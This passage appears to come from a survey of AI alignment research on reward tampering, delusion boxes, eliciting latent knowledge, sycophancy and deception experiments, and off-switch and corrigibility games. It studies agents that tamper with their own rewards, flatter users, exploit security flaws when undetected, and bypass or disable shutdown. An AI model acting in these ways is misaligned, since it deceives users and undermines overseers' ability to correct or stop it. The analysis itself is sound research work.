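Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but the pictures show it only if it has reached the news. The person gives a low rank to worlds where mass graves are visible but does not notice the genocide in the others. The system may conclude that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

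The system could ask people to rank its actions instead of pictures of the results. But people can't foresee everything an action will cause, and some actions won't fit into their models at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern person's model. The system could instead watch how people behave, but many of us care about the happiness of strangers whom our choices will never affect, so nothing we do reveals how much we care.

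In 2020 Wentworth considered this the main conceptual obstacle to aligning AI. Ghosts are the most striking example but perhaps not the most important. Even when a thing exists and the agent's model represents it, designers still need a way to make the agent's goal refer to that thing rather than to people's impressions of it.

### Goals about observations

The format of an agent's observations usually stays the same when its model changes, so a designer can avoid ontological crises by defining utility over observations alone. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, works this way, maximising the rewards it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

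In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) show what can happen to the proxy by giving an AIXI-like agent a delusion box, a device that lets the agent replace its incoming observations with any others it chooses. The box stands for any real means of tampering with an agent's own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards.

An agent that maximises reward sets the box to deliver the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau show that it will do this if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 / (2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects per step without the box. It may do so at lower probabilities too. If r is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. An agent that seeks a particular goal, defined by what it observes, uses the box to produce the observations that count as success. An agent that tries to predict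 its observations uses the box to make them monotonous.

Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone most of the time, because the box's output can teach it nothing about the world behind it. Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments rather than full proofs. They also consider an environment that can alter the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the reward-maximising agent then has the same best policy as an agent that aims only to survive. The reward-maximising agent needs the box to fake only the reward, so that it can keep watching the real world for threats.

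### Goals about modelled states

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because of what his mental model tells him about them. He would avoid a delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were. He proposes that an agent should first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the states of that model. Since it does not know the state for certain, it averages:

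utility of a history h = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z), summed over every sequence z of states that the model allows.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a hidden on/off switch, which it sets at random every four steps. The agent sees the switch's position unless it uses a delusion box to choose what it sees, and it scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. With the box off, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. With the box always on, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

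If we change the goal so that the agent scores by predicting what it will see, the box becomes worth using:

| What the agent has to predict | Box off | Box on |
|---|---|---|
| Its next observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The modelled position of the switch | 0.875 | 0.5 |

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for a more general class of agents. An agent gains nothing by deluding itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world and not on its delusions about it.

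Hibbard's repair has limits, most of which he points out himself. He demonstrates it with two examples but has no general proof. His agents avoid the box only because they need fresh information, so in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing if it stopped looking. The repair also requires the model to be right about the things that matter. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard writes that someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

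Reference is also a problem here, because the designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what the agent should look for. Hibbard suggests goals such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", with text, pictures or recordings to identify John Smith. The agent has to find something in its model that fits the description. If it finds nothing, it fails or keeps searching, and if it finds several candidates, the goal is ambiguous. Hibbard expects designers who know the physical world to write descriptions that work. That may be reasonable for identifying a man with a name and address, but it is less convincing for describing his health. It also assumes that the model contains something that matches the description.

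### Tampering with rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can corrupt its rewards. The agent can change the program that calculates them or feed that program false information. The paper's example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers only want this agent to collect diamonds and leave the rocks, so it is unrelated to Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser.

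In one version, the reward program mistakenly rewards collecting rocks and penalises collecting diamonds. Visiting the user corrects this, but the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets the program to reward both and collects everything. The usual remedy is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward program, so it gains nothing by changing the program to give more reward later.

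This remedy comes in two forms. In the first, the agent takes into account that a corrected program would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. In the second, it plans as though its current program will always guide it, so it has no reason to avoid the correction or to tamper. It passes the user in the course of its work and, once corrected, collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about what the user wants. If this agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user first.

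In another version, the reward depends on what the agent's camera sees, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. An ordinary agent covers its whole view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues consider a version of Hibbard's solution, in which the reward program examines the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. The pictures then don't increase the reward, because the agent knows they are fake.

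But the reward program has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that reads only the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour although nothing in the world had changed, which is a small ontological crisis. An agent that foresees this change may have a reason to keep its old model and refuse a more accurate one. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can lack this motive if it plans as though its current model will always guide it, provided that its reward program stays fixed and nothing outside the agent responds directly to its model.

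The problem of interpretation remains. If the reward program misreads some beliefs, the agent can earn rewards by coming to hold them. The beliefs also have to contain the relevant fact. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations encourages it to track progress on a task only if some possible observation could reveal that progress. These designs also don't help anyone choose a good reward, and they assume that an agent pursues the reward it is given, whereas a trained agent may learn another goal that happened to fit its training.

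### Getting an AI to report what it knows

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu presented the problem of reading an agent's beliefs as a research challenge in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after any series of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, leaving the video unchanged. If the predictor has modelled the theft, it contains information that someone watching the video lacks.

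The obvious approach is to train a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can label the training cases in which they know the answer. The reporter is meant to become what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports whether it is in the vault. But it might instead become a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

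The translator and the simulator give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly, so the training data cannot separate them. If a trick has led people to mislabel a few cases, the simulator fits the labels better. After a well-hidden theft, the translator would answer that the diamond is gone, and the simulator that it is safe.

A designer could favour simpler reporters and hope that the translator is simpler than a simulation of a human viewer. Christiano and colleagues answer that whether it is simpler depends on the predictor's ontology. If the predictor has a variable for the diamond's position, translation may be easy. If the predictor represents the vault in terms unlike any that people use, the translator might have to be more complicated than the simulation. They looked for a plausible counterexample to each proposal in their report and found one every time.

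This is a demanding standard, because a method can fail in an imagined worst case and still work on the systems people build. How close those systems come to the worst case will depend largely on whether they and people divide up the world in similar ways.

### Do capable learners arrive at the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that an AI's model will share some human concepts, because those concepts reflect patterns in the world that any good predictor will find useful. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth remarks that even an alien should notice that studying one tree tells it something about others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the likely meanings in mind. It also cites evidence that neural networks contain recognisable human concepts and that different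 networks develop similar internal representations.

Work on natural latents gives a condition under which one agent can be sure that another's model contains a given concept. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) illustrates the idea with a drawing. Alice draws random green and purple lines, copies the picture, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Someone who has seen Alice's picture needs to remember only the green lines to predict Bob's picture.

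The green lines have two properties, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that once you know the lines, you can learn nothing more about one picture from the rest of the other. Redundancy means that you can read the lines off either picture alone. A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent. In a container of gas at a steady temperature, the temperature is approximately a natural latent between two well-separated regions. You can measure it in either region, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the details of one region from the details of the other.

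Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has latent variables that fully explain how those parts are related. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's variable is a natural latent, the other agent's variables determine its value, whatever those other variables are. The other agent's variables must capture all the information the two parts share, and this includes all the information in the natural latent, because redundancy means that both parts contain it.

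They also prove the converse. The second agent could use either of the two parts as its explanation, for instance by remembering all of Alice's picture or all of Bob's. So a variable that the first agent can recover from every possible explanation must be readable from each picture alone. Under these assumptions, nothing weaker than a natural latent guarantees translation.

Real concepts fit only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Their example is a coin of unknown bias tossed in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias also knows which side that was to within about 0.12 bits.

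That approximation is good for a coin but would be poor for a rare danger. If 1% of piles contain an animal, the total uncertainty about whether a given pile contains one is only 0.08 bits, so an agent whose variables held no information about animals would still be within 0.12 bits. The conditions would have to hold much more exactly to guarantee that another agent represents something so rare.

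The theorem's assumptions raise further doubts. The agents must divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions about them, but people want to understand advanced AI systems partly because those systems may predict better than they can. Each agent's model must also fully explain how the parts are related. An agent trained on a narrow reward may not have such a model, because value equivalence allows it to leave out whatever does not affect the reward. Natural latents also do not always exist. For example, a sleeping cat makes a pile warm without making it move, so movement alone is not enough to tell whether a cat is there.

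Even if the guarantee holds, it shows only that the second agent's variables determine the concept. The formula that recovers the concept from those variables could be too complicated for anyone to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. In the vault example, the theorem might show that the predictor's variables determine where the diamond is and still not help anyone build the translator.

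*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post by a sympathetic reader who is studying Wentworth's work, also criticises it for having too few concrete examples and linking them only loosely to the mathematics. *The Plan − 2025 Update*, a progress report on the research programme, says its main source of feedback is checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. That is a sensible place to start, but success with systems such as gases would not show that the method works for concepts such as suffering or consent.

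*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that existing human languages cannot adequately describe the concepts inside these models and that people will need new words for them. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods for separating known concepts inside language models and found that each concept was spread over many internal features and that altering one feature often affected several concepts. This makes it harder to attach a goal to a concept, or to check an agent's beliefs about it, even when the model has the concept. The finding does not refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a network can hold a familiar concept in a form that is hard to isolate.

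## Arguments about what the agent does not know, including what it cannot represent

An agent can have the right concepts and the right goal and still do harm because it is wrong about its situation. A coin can illustrate three kinds of ignorance. If an agent knows that a coin is fair, it still can't predict the next toss, and further study won't help, because the uncertainty comes from chance in the world. If it knows that the coin lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time, but not which, it is uncertain between known hypotheses, and watching tosses will reduce that uncertainty. If the coin is fair but the agent considers only 30% and 60%, its model doesn't include the true probability.

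Two agents can give the same probability to heads but have different kinds of ignorance. One knows that the coin lands heads 45% of the time. The other thinks the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 30% of the time or one that lands heads 60% of the time, so it also puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 45%. Both would accept the same bets on a single toss, but only the second agent has a reason to pay for practice tosses first.

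### How evidence can make an agent confident and wrong

Suppose the agent starts out evenly split between 30% and 60%, and the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 60%, because 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.7, or 4/7. A hundred tosses of a fair coin bring fifty heads on average, so the expected log odds in favour of 60% are

50 × ln 2 + 50 × ln (4/7) ≈ 6.7,

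which corresponds to odds of about 800 to 1. The result varies from run to run, and in about 14% of runs there are so few heads that the agent favours 30% instead. After a thousand tosses, the typical odds in favour of 60% are about 10²⁹ to 1.

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly. The 60% hypothesis is closer to the truth than the 30% one, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.020 per toss against 0.087. But the agent will now pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and lose 5 cents on average each time. It also sees almost no value in further information, because it calculates that it has hardly anything left to learn.

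The agent could have avoided this by giving the fair coin even a small chance at the start. With a 1% chance, that hypothesis would typically overtake the 60% hypothesis after about 190 tosses, but with a chance of zero it never would. The agent could also check how surprising the results are under the hypothesis it considers most likely. If the coin really landed heads 60% of the time, fewer than one in a billion runs of a thousand tosses would give 500 heads or fewer. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check, because it only compares the hypotheses on the agent's list. The check can show that the list is wrong, but not what is missing from it.

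### Becoming aware of a new possibility

When a possibility is missing from someone's model, economists call this unawareness. Ordinary probability theory has no rule for adding the possibility, because updating can only move probability between possibilities already in the model. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) propose a theory of how a rational person's beliefs should change as awareness grows. In an earlier version of the paper, they distinguish the discovery of new consequences, new acts, and new links between acts and consequences. For the recycling robot, a crushed animal might be a new consequence, and shaking the pile might be a new act. If the robot knew about cats and crushing but had never connected compacting a pile with crushing a cat, that connection would be a new link. Discovering it would lead the robot to consider possible an event it had considered impossible.

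When a person learns something in the ordinary way, they rule out some possibilities and the probabilities of the others rise in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism also keeps the ratios between the existing possibilities the same when new ones are added. Suppose the robot thinks a pile is dry cloth with a probability of 80% and damp cloth with a probability of 20%. It then becomes aware of animals and gives that possibility 2%. The probabilities of dry and damp cloth should fall to 78.4% and 19.6%, which keeps their ratio at four to one. Karni and Vierø derive reverse Bayesianism from assumptions about choices, including that a person's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which other acts are under consideration.

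The rule doesn't explain where the 2% comes from, and any other figure would preserve the ratio equally well. Some philosophers also object that a new possibility can change how we should weigh the old ones against each other. If the robot thinks a pile is wool rather than cotton because the pile feels warm, it should become less sure of this once it learns that a sleeping cat can also make a pile warm.

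Karni and Vierø (2016) go further and model people who expect to discover things that they cannot yet imagine. Such a person assigns a probability to discovering an unknown consequence, and a utility to that consequence without being able to describe it. This would let an agent keep some doubt about its list of possibilities. Suppose the recycling robot reserves 1% for an unknown result of compacting and values it at −2,000. Compacting is then worth 9.9 − 20 = −10.1, so the robot won't do it. But if it also subtracts the same 20 from the values of checking the pile and leaving it alone, the ranking of the three options doesn't change and it compacts as before. The doubt is useful only if it lowers the value of some actions more than others, and for that the robot needs some reason to think that crushing things is riskier than looking at them.

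### When actions produce the evidence

The coin lands the same way whatever the agent believes about it. In many other situations, an agent's beliefs determine its actions and its actions determine what evidence it sees, so a mistaken belief can keep the agent from seeing the evidence that would correct it. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models a theory of such loops by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo.

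The theory assumes that an agent chooses from a limited set of models of its environment. It acts, adopts the model that best fits the resulting data, and then takes the action that is best according to that model. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under the model that best fits the data it produces. More generally, an action is Berk–Nash rationalisable if it belongs to a set of actions that are each optimal under some belief learned from taking actions in that set. This broader definition also covers agents whose behaviour never stabilises. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under certain conditions, every action a Bayesian learner keeps taking in the long run is rationalisable.

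Xu and colleagues use the theory to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, a user makes a false claim, and the agent can agree or correct it. The user then approves of the answer or doesn't. Let p_S be the probability of approval for agreeing and p_H the probability of approval for correcting. The agent doesn't treat these as two separate numbers. It believes that agreeing wins approval with some probability θ and that correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a world in which users usually approve of both. Its best-fitting value is

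θ = (share of answers that agree) × p_S + (share that correct) × (1 − p_H),

and it agrees whenever θ is above one half.

Suppose users approve of 70% of agreements and 90% of corrections. An agent that always agrees will estimate θ at 0.7 and conclude that users would approve of only 30% of corrections, so it has no reason to try one. An agent that always corrects will estimate θ at 0.1 and keep correcting. An agent that does some of each will drift towards agreeing if it already agrees more than two thirds of the time, and towards correcting otherwise. The next table compares this agent with one that knows both probabilities.

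| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Agent with the mistaken model | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 80% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 70% | 90% | Either, depending on its history | Corrects |
| 20% | 40% | Keeps switching | Corrects |

An agent with a correct model is honest whenever p_H is greater than p_S. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only rationalisable action for the agent with the mistaken model if and only if p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. They get the same result for hallucination by replacing agreement with a fluent false answer, and correction with a true but less polished one.

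The proof is sound, but the threshold of one half comes from the assumption that the agent's two probabilities add up to 1. If they added up to 1.4, always agreeing would sustain itself only when p_S was above 0.7. More generally, rewarding honesty more than flattery may not be enough to make an agent honest if it rarely tries honesty and misjudges what would happen if it did.

### Testing the theory on language models

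Xu and colleagues tested this prediction on what they describe as six model families, though the models come from four developers: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They instructed each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score", then gave it fifty questions containing false claims, such as that the earth is flat. The model could either agree with each claim or correct it. The experimenters awarded the score at random, using probabilities that stayed fixed within each run. They tested a hundred combinations of probabilities, with ten runs for each. Because their weights didn't change, the models could learn only from a record of their last ten answers and scores.

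The results were much like the table. The median model almost never agreed when only corrections usually earned a point, and almost always agreed when only agreement did. When both usually earned a point, the outcome varied widely between runs. Models switched most often when neither usually earned a point.

The experiment shows that these models can get stuck on a worse action, but not that a mistaken model of human approval is the cause. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that the results definitively rule out the standard account, in which agents have correct models. A learner could estimate the two probabilities separately, assume 50% for any action missing from its last ten answers, and choose the action with the higher estimate. It would show much the same pattern without confusing agreement with honesty. The short record also makes the task hard. If a model's last ten answers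 were five agreements and five corrections, with true success rates of 70% and 90%, corrections would have the better record only about 66% of the time.

A second experiment dealt with deception. At each of fifty steps, a model could report a security flaw for a guaranteed 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if it escaped detection and losing 100 if it was caught. Exploiting is worth more on average only if the risk of being caught is below 45%. In the theory, an agent that can only believe the risk is below this threshold will always exploit the flaw, whatever happens, and one that can only believe the risk is above it will always report. If an agent's beliefs can fall on either side, honesty can be stable simply because the agent never tries exploiting the flaw and so never learns how risky that is, though an optimistic agent may still try.

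The models behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In the overconfident condition, they exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught, and in the pessimistic condition they almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models whose beliefs could fall anywhere from 10% to 60% exploited it less often as the risk rose, but many still did so above the threshold.

But the experimenters had written these beliefs into the prompts. They told the overconfident models to put the risk below 10% and to rarely update it, even after failures. They told the pessimistic models to put it above 90% and that safety was their highest priority, which changes the models' values as well as their beliefs. So the results show that the models followed instructions about how to estimate risk, but are weak evidence about whether training leaves models with beliefs that experience can't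 correct.

Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs rather than on the size of rewards and penalties. This does not hold in general, because the 45% threshold in their formula depends on the payoffs. If the penalty rose from 100 to 1,000, an overconfident agent that cannot estimate the risk above 10% would start to report after repeated failures, because exploiting the flaw would be worth 90 − 100 = −10. An agent that always puts the risk at 90% would exploit the flaw for a prize of 2,000, because doing so would be worth 200 − 90 = 110.

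They recommend designing agents that cannot believe an unsafe action is low-risk. Designers might add a separate risk-assessment module with a fixed minimum risk estimate, train on more examples of failure, or remove parts of a network. The experiments tested none of these methods. A minimum could be a sensible precaution for a known danger, but designers can't set one for an event that the agent's model doesn't contain. A minimum also makes the model wrong on purpose, so the agent would never learn that an action was safe after all.

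### Treating a reward as evidence

An agent's doubt about its own goal can also protect people. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. She tests it on lawns and dirt paths. She never thinks of lava, so she gives it no penalty. When the robot later comes across lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless result, and the robot may drive straight in.

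An ordinary robot treats the reward function as the definition of what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that it should treat the function as evidence about what she wants, given the conditions she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × intended value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training).

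The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written reward which rewards the designer may have intended. Training had no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, and the robot can't tell which of them Alice meant.

Doubt about the reward changes the robot's behaviour only if it affects how the robot plans. Suppose a shortcut over lava is worth 8 if lava is harmless and −100 if it isn't, while the way around is worth 5. A robot that thinks there is a 1% chance of harm and maximises the average reward will take the shortcut, because its average is 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 100 = 6.92. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the method with risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains that a planner can maximise the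 worst-case reward for each state or for a whole route, which here would mean going around the lava, or it can compare each state's reward with a baseline.

The experiments took place in a small grid world. In one example, a robot that took its reward literally crossed the lava, while a robot that doubted it went around. In another, some squares looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to another. The literal robot went to these squares, while the doubting robot went to a square that both sensors read as the target. Some versions were harder because the robot had no category for lava and had to work from raw sensor readings.

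This method could help with a value that designers forgot. If nobody tested the recycling robot on piles with animals in them, the lack of a penalty for crushing animals is weak evidence that its designers don't care about animals. But the method works only if the robot's list of possible rewards includes one that depends on whatever distinguishes these piles, and if its sensors can detect the difference. If lava and dirt gave identical readings, the robot would have no reason to hesitate. The method's caution would also keep the robot away from harmless things it hadn't seen before, such as a carpet.

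### The off-switch game

A robot that is unsure of its goal may also have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight. It can propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

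Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance the action is worth +20 and a 30% chance it is worth −30. The person knows which is true and allows the action only if it is good for her.

Act at once: 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5

Propose and wait: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14

Switch itself off: 0

The robot should wait, even though it believes the action is probably good. The person's decision reveals without error whether the action is good, and the robot loses nothing by waiting for it, so the difference of 9 is the value of that information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the switch went off at random, rather than depending on the action's value, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to leave it working.

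The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 19.5 and waiting is worth 19.8. The robot will then bypass the person if asking her lowers the payoff by more than 0.3.

Human error makes a bigger difference. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting in the first example is worth 14 − 23e, which is still better than acting as long as e is below 39%. But for the robot that is 99% sure, e has to be below about 1.5%. It will bypass anyone who makes mistakes more often than that. Sometimes this is the right thing to do, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also study people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell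 curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average sensitivity of the person's decision to the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess).

The robot's doubt and the person's good sense increase the first term. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overrides were random.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More doubt than that strengthened their incentive to wait but eventually reduced the value they produced, and the reduction was sharper when they had more actions to choose from. In the first example, if each question takes up 10 points' worth of a person's time, waiting is worth only 4 and the robot does better by acting.

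Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person is the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide.

### When the doubt is in the wrong place

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), nature first draws the action's value from a probability distribution. The robot's safety depends on how accurate its beliefs about that distribution are. Suppose the true figures are still 70% and 30%, but the robot is certain the action is worth +20. It now expects 20 from acting and 20 from waiting, so even a slight loss from waiting or a slight chance of human error is enough to make it act. If someone presses the switch, the robot can explain this only as a mistake.

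*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot can ignore an order to stop even when it has plenty of doubt. The robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on a preference that only the person knows, though the robot knows that the two possible preferences are equally likely. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error in the formula that converts the preference into a value.

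| Person's preference | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, by the faulty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second possibility | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot is unsure of the person's preference, but the risky action looks better to it in either case, so nothing the person does can give it a reason to choose differently. It does serious damage in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the person can make up in the other games. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. Carey notes that a mistaken prior would cause the same problem.

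If the designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can gain an average of 0.9 per game by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. This works only if the robot can't avoid situations in which the switch is available, which a robot that expects to gain 54 will do if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on works if avoiding the switch would leave it worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch would leave it even slightly better off.

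In another of Carey's examples, the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. One proposed safeguard has the robot obey orders for a trial period while it checks how well it can predict them. The person always orders the good action, but whenever the robot chooses for itself, it performs the bad one. Because its model doesn't distinguish the two, the robot sees its predictions come true every time. It passes the check and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down again.

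Carey's games don't show how often such errors happen, since the 10% is an assumption. But other work suggests that learning people's goals from their behaviour is easy to get wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies methods that infer a reward function from someone's actions, using a model of how people's actions relate to what they want. Very small errors in that model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Carey's preferred safeguard is a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot's uncertainty about its goal could still be useful alongside such a module, but the module shouldn't depend on that uncertainty.

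### Planning for the worst plausible world

The off-switch game deals with doubt about what people want. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply a similar idea to doubt about how the world works. Their agent gives a probability to each of many world models. It takes the most probable models, one after another, until together they cover more than a chosen share β of its belief. Then it picks the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models:

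policy = the π that maximises the minimum of V(π, ν), over every model ν in the chosen set,

where V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in model ν.

Suppose the recycling robot is 99.5% sure of a model in which piles never contain animals, and gives the other 0.5% to a model in which one pile in ten contains an animal. With the same payoffs as before, compacting is worth 10 in the first model and 9 − 100 = −91 in the second. Checking first is worth 9 in the first model and 8 in the second.

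| Agent | Compact | Check first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over both models | 9.495 | 8.995 | Compact |
| Pessimistic, β = 99% | 10 | 9 | Compact |
| Pessimistic, β = 99.9% | −91 | 8 | Check first |

If the robot's probabilities are right, it loses half a point per pile by being more pessimistic. The pessimism helps when the robot is overconfident and the second model is much more likely to be true than it thinks. With β at 99%, the robot ignores the second model and is less cautious than one that averages.

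A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so it might never learn. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor according to its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

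Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that, for a suitable class of events, designers can choose the set of models and β so that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes an event that has never happened before, though the mentor still may. This result addresses unforeseen harm unusually directly, because the designers don't have to know in advance which event they are worried about.

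The guarantee holds only if the true world is among the agent's models, so no value of β would make a robot avoid crushing animals if none of its models included animals. Cohen and Hutter can satisfy this condition by including every world that a computer could simulate in a certain general sense, but no real machine can do the necessary calculations. Developers of learned world models use approximations that need less computation, such as penalties for plans on which several models disagree. The guarantee also covers only what has never happened before, so it no longer applies to crushing animals once the mentor has crushed one. The agent will also avoid unprecedented good things along with bad ones.

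More pessimism isn't always safer. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which agents that always planned for the worst possible result did more harm than good. Almost any action could conceivably end badly. A pile left alone might catch fire, and opening one to check might frighten an animal into the machinery. An agent that took every possibility equally seriously could find all its options equally terrible and have no reason to prefer checking a pile to compacting it. Setting β below 100% avoids this by dropping the least probable models, but the designer has to choose the cut-off without knowing how improbable the agent will consider the danger that turns out to be real.

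## Experiments with agents that learn by reinforcement

Most of the arguments so far concern an agent that already has a model or a list of possible models. In reinforcement-learning experiments, the agent has to build its model from experience, and researchers can check that model against the true environment.

### From Dyna to Dreamer

The basic design goes back to Dyna, a family of systems that alternate between acting in the world and practising on a learned model of it. Sutton tested it on a navigation task in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990). In the version called Dyna-Q, the agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. After a real step, it moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. It also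 records in its model which state and reward followed. Then it picks some remembered states and actions, looks up what the model predicts for them, and updates its estimates as though it had just taken those steps.

Suppose the only reward lies ten steps along a corridor. Without a model, the agent's first successful trip changes only its estimate for the last step. Each later trip extends the change back one square, so the first square's estimate rises only on the tenth successful trip. With Dyna, the agent can make the other nine updates after a single trip by simulating steps with its model. But if someone then blocks the corridor, the agent will keep simulating the old route until real steps correct the model. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* already describes learned world models as "ofttimes incorrect".

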